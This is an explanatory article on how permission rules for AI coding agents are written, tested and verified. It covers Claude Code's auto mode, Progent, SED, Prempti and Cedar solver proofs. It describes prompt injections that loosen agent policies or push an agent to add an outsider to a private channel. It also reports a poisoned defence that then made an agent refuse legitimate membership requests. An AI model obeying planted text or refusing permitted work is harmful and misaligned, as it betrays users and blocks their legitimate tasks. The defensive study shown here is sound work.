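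A person should decide when a mistake would be serious and permanent, or when only a person knows the answer. Some users of auto mode already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

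People will read these reviews only if they are rare, but rarity may not be enough. Even early in their sessions, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The content of the prompt probably matters too. Users push back far more often on plans than on single commands, so a prompt might work better if it described the consequences in plain language, as a plan does, instead of showing a raw command. Neither company has published a test of this.

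For the old branches, a rule would protect `main` whatever the developer says. The classifier could let the agent delete local branches whose work is already on the server. Before the agent deleted anything on the server, the harness would list the branches with their owners and ask the developer which ones she meant.

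## Who writes the rules, and how are mistakes in them found?

A rule that protects `main` works only if somebody wrote it correctly and no other rule overrides it. Many rules on developers' computers come from people who just wanted fewer permission prompts.

### Rules that users write to avoid prompts

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt, according to Anthropic. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as broad as allowing every command, because it runs any code the agent writes, including programs that delete files or start other commands. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with such rules was growing by about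 five percentage points every five weeks.

A developer working on the invoice bug approves a short Python script that prints a date, and a minute later the agent tries to run a slightly different one. A rule for the first script doesn't cover the second, so the approval prompts continue until she allows all Python scripts. The prompts then stop, and she has little reason to narrow the rule later.

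Auto mode ignores rules that allow the whole shell, any interpreter or a package manager's run command, because the commands they cover would otherwise skip its classifier. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic admits that its list of overly broad rules will inevitably be incomplete. The ignored rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode, so they are worth deleting.

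### Rules from a security team

A central security team knows things that a developer may not, such as which databases hold customer records. In Claude Code, the team can distribute managed settings, and developers can add their own entries but not remove the team's. However, Anthropic explains that the classifier treats a developer's "allow" entry as an exception to the organisation's "soft deny" entries, so a team might think it has stopped agents from publishing to an outside service when one developer's exception permits it. A ban that must apply to everyone belongs in the managed permission rules.

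A security team can't foresee what each task will require. If it forbids all package installation, developers will soon ask for exemptions, and a general exemption may allow more than any of them needs. The team is better placed to write a few bans that apply to every task than to decide which files an agent may edit to correct a date.

### Rules that a model drafts for each task

Progent, a system from researchers at the University of California, adds a set of rules for the task at hand. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe rules with five parts: whether to allow or forbid, the tool, conditions on its arguments, a fallback if Progent refuses the call, and a priority. In the paper's notation, two rules for the invoice agent might look like this:

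```text
forbid push when { branch == "main" }
  fallback request user inspection priority 1

allow push when { branch match "feature/.*" }
  fallback return "Use a feature branch" priority 1
```

When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks the rules for that tool in order of priority, starting with the highest. Where priorities are equal, it checks prohibitions before permissions. The first rule whose conditions match decides whether the call is allowed, and if none matches, Progent refuses the call. When a call is refused, the fallback can end the run, ask the user, or return a message so that the agent can try something else. In Progent, unlike in Cedar, a permission with a higher priority can override a prohibition. This makes exceptions easy to write, but someone could also cancel a prohibition by accident.

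People write the general rules, which apply to every task. A model then drafts the rules for a particular task from the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It leaves out tools that the task doesn't need and limits the arguments the others can take.

Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark in which the attacker can also add a malicious tool to the agent's toolset. The table gives results from an earlier version of the paper.

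| Benchmark | Who wrote the rules | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No rules | 41.2% | 53.4% |
| AgentDojo | People allowed common read-only tools, a model wrote the rest | 2.2% | 61.2% |
| ASB | No rules | 70.3% | 71.1% |
| ASB | A model | 7.3% | 68.6% |
| ASB | People | 0% | 69.4% |

On AgentDojo, the rules helped agents finish their work under attack, probably because the agents spent less effort on the attacker's task. Without an attack, task completion fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. In the paper's latest version, Progent reduces successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, and model-written rules reduce them from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB.

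The hand-written rules allowed only tools that the developers trusted, and every attack depended on a tool that the attacker had added, so the zero for those rules is less impressive than it looks. Still, the comparison shows that people can contribute knowledge missing from the user's request. Most of the model's failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones, and the developers already knew which tools to trust.

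None of these tasks involved fixing software. A model drafting rules for a bug fix would have to allow `npm test`, no matter what code the tests run.

### Can planted text loosen the rules?

The first draft of the rules is fairly safe from prompt injection, because the model writes it before the agent reads any files or messages. This assumes the request itself is trustworthy. If a developer pastes a customer's bug report into her request, the model that writes the rules also reads the customer's text.

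Fixed rules can also be too strict, since a task may turn out to need a tool that the request didn't suggest. Progent can therefore revise the rules as the agent works. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, this raised the completion rate when there was no attack from 61.9% to 90.5%. But the model revising the rules has to read tool results, which may contain text planted by an attacker, and weaker models handled this badly. With Llama 3.3 70B revising the rules, the share of attacks that succeeded on these tasks rose from zero to 35.2%.

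To limit this risk, Progent has a model decide, before it receives the tool's result, whether a revision is needed, and no revision can change the general rules. In the latest version, a further check follows each revision, and a user can refuse to widen the agent's permissions. In one test setting, Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious user who would never approve a malicious payment address. That assumption is optimistic, because the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught few dangerous commands.

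Shi and colleagues also tried attacks written to influence the revisions. In the earlier version, these raised the overall attack success rate from 2.2% to at most 4.0%, but one of them raised the rate on the banking tasks from 2.8% to 12.5%. For the latest version, the researchers simulated a user who approved every change, and the attacks still had little effect.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, independently tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent did no better, with a rate of 2.6%. They tried only one template for the adapted attack, so a more determined attacker might succeed more often. They also note that having a model write the policy makes it harder to meet a long-standing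 requirement for a reference monitor, that people be able to verify it.

Hand-written rules avoid the risk of planted text, but people can still make mistakes in them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on those rules being correct and complete. It is sensible for people to write the bans that protect production systems and for a model to draft narrower limits within them. A bad draft could then give the agent too much freedom within the task, but it couldn't lift a ban.

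### Rules learned from past behaviour

Rules can also come from logs of what agents have done. Claude Code has a command that scans recent sessions and proposes an allowlist of common read-only commands for the user to review, so the user doesn't have to guess what the agent needs. But users approve nearly every permission prompt, so a command having run before is weak evidence that it was safe.

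A defence can also learn prohibitions from attacks. In SED, a model judges whether a completed session was harmful, and if so, another model call writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, found that one successful injection could cause SED to write too broad a rule. Planted text led an agent to add an outsider to a private Slack channel. SED should have written a rule against changing a channel's members at the request of untrusted text, but it often wrote one against membership changes in general.

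The agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people before the attack, but only 18 (36%) afterwards. It still did unrelated tasks and resisted the original kind of injection, so a test that checked only security would have missed the damage. In a second batch of runs, the completion rate after the attack was 52%, but the agent refused at least one legitimate request in every run of both batches.

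The attack works only if the agent follows the first injection. Three other models resisted it, so SED had no harmful session to learn from. Even without an attacker, SED learned overly strict rules when its judge mistook legitimate but sensitive actions for harmful ones.

Noor and Jiang reduced the problem by checking each new rule before SED stored it. A model invents eight legitimate requests similar to the blocked action. The check looks for a condition on who made the request and tests whether the rule would refuse any of the eight. If the rule is too broad, a model rewrites it up to twice, and the new version must still catch the original attack. Of 25 proposed rules, 15 were already narrow enough, the procedure narrowed 9, and 1 remained too broad. A coding team could run a similar check after an incident. If a malicious package caused the incident, for example, the team could confirm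 that a proposed ban still lets the agent install the packages the project already lists.

### Watching before blocking

A team can discover many overly strict rules by running them without enforcing them. Prempti, an experimental tool for Claude Code introduced in May 2026, can run rules this way. It builds on Falco, an open-source program that detects suspicious behaviour on servers. According to Falco's *Introducing Prempti*, the tool intercepts each tool call before it runs and compares it with the rules. In guardrails mode, it allows the call, denies it or asks the user. In monitor mode, it only logs the result.

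CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, recommends starting with a few sessions in monitor mode and adjusting the rules before turning on enforcement. For example, Prempti's default rules deny access to `/etc`, a folder of system settings that on many Linux computers includes the time zone. An agent investigating the wrong dates in the invoice bug has a good reason to read that setting. In monitor mode, the developer would see in the log that the rules would have blocked the read, and could permit that one file.

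Monitor mode is much less useful for finding rules that are too broad. A few ordinary sessions probably won't include an attack, and if a dangerous command matches no rule, somebody has to spot it among hundreds of harmless ones. Like other hooks, Prempti checks only the tool call, so its log wouldn't show what a program did after it started. Since monitor mode blocks nothing, the trial should run in a sandbox without production credentials.

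### Test cases for each rule

A developer can test rare and dangerous requests without waiting for an agent to make them. For the two Cedar rules about pushing code, she might start with these:

```text
push to feature/invoice-dates, tests passed    -> permit
push to feature/invoice-dates, tests failed    -> deny
push to feature/invoice-dates, no test result  -> deny
push to main, tests passed                     -> deny
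```

The third case, which is easy to forget, catches a policy that treats a missing result as a success. The tests can run automatically whenever somebody changes a rule, without an agent having to act. Codex has a command for this kind of offline check, `codex execpolicy check`, according to *Security & Sandboxing*, a commentator's site.

Tests can have gaps too. A developer can look for them with a mutation test, which involves deliberately breaking a rule and checking whether any test fails. Suppose the developer deletes the rule that forbids agents to push to `main`. All four tests still pass because Cedar denies by default, so a colleague might remove the rule as redundant. To prevent this, the developer can add a test that temporarily permits pushes to all branches and confirms that Cedar still denies a push to `main`.

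### Proving that a request is never permitted

However many tests she writes, they cover only particular requests. A solver is a program that can reason about every possible request at once. Cedar suits this kind of analysis because it has no loops, so software can translate its policies into logical formulas. The developer states a property that must always hold:

```text
for every agent a and every context c:
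    decide(a, push, main, c) ≠ permit
```

The solver then searches for a counterexample, in this case an agent's request to push to `main` that some rule permits and no rule forbids. The ban on pushing to `main` has no conditions, so it matches every such request and no counterexample can exist. This proves the property, and the proof still holds if other teams add permissions.

Suppose a colleague later exempts urgent fixes from the ban, and another team permits any push that passes its tests. Each change may look reasonable to its reviewer. The solver would combine them and return a concrete request that breaks the property, namely an urgent push to `main` with passing tests.

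In AWS's AgentCore, a developer can describe a rule in plain English and have the service draft it in Cedar. The service checks the draft against the tool definitions and uses automated reasoning to flag policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy, such as one that requires a branch to be called `main` and also to begin with "feature/". A solver is useful here because a model's translation from English can be valid Cedar and still mean the wrong thing.

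Shi and colleagues use a solver to warn rule writers when two conditions for the same tool can both match one call. Progent's latest version also uses a solver to check rules against all possible calls. Comparing new rules with old ones in this way can reduce approval requests, because the user has no added permission to review if the new rules permit nothing that the old ones refused.

The proof covers only the property somebody thought to state. Merging a pull request also changes `main`, but it is a different action from pushing, so an agent might still be able to do it. The proof also assumes that the harness reports the branch correctly and sends every push to the decision point.

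### Are logic rules better than a model's judgement?

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) compared three ways to apply the same policy: logic rules, ordinary code, and a language model given the policy as instructions. With logic rules, the programmer states facts and conditions, and a solver works out what follows. For example, a rule might reject any tool that can both run shell commands and reach the network. All three versions received the same structured facts about each tool, so none had better information than the others.

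In 20 scenarios, the system had to decide whether a tool's action suited the task. Twelve involved a single action and eight a sequence, such as reading customer records from a database and then updating a project on GitHub. All three versions judged all 20 correctly. Without explicit rules in its instructions, the model judged only 15 correctly, blocking four harmless scenarios and allowing a dangerous one. The ordinary code allowed four dangerous sequences after the researchers removed its rules about combinations.

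Stating the policy clearly therefore mattered more here than whether a solver, a program or a model applied it. But Ravindran and Deochake developed the scenarios alongside the rules, so the perfect scores mainly show that each version followed the policy as written.

Deciding which tools to admit was harder. The test had eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants of real ones. The logic rules and the model each rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones when given all the evidence, including source code. The ordinary code rejected all eight malicious tools but also five harmless ones. One harmless tool that the logic rules rejected was a terminal controller, whose purpose is to run code and capture the screen, although both abilities are risky.

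Logic rules have practical advantages even when their answers are no better than a model's. They give the same answer every time, and a reviewer can trace a refusal to a particular rule. The model needed about 2,700 tokens of input for each decision about an action, while the solver needed negligible computation. Most of the work was writing the rules and their exceptions.

Ravindran and Deochake warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time, and a missing rule can let a dangerous sequence through without an error. They recommend checking that tests exercise every rule, adding mutation tests and formal properties, and having other people write some of the scenarios. Someone who didn't write the invoice agent's policy might ask whether the agent can publish a preview after reading customer data, even if the policy's writers had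 concentrated on protecting `main`.
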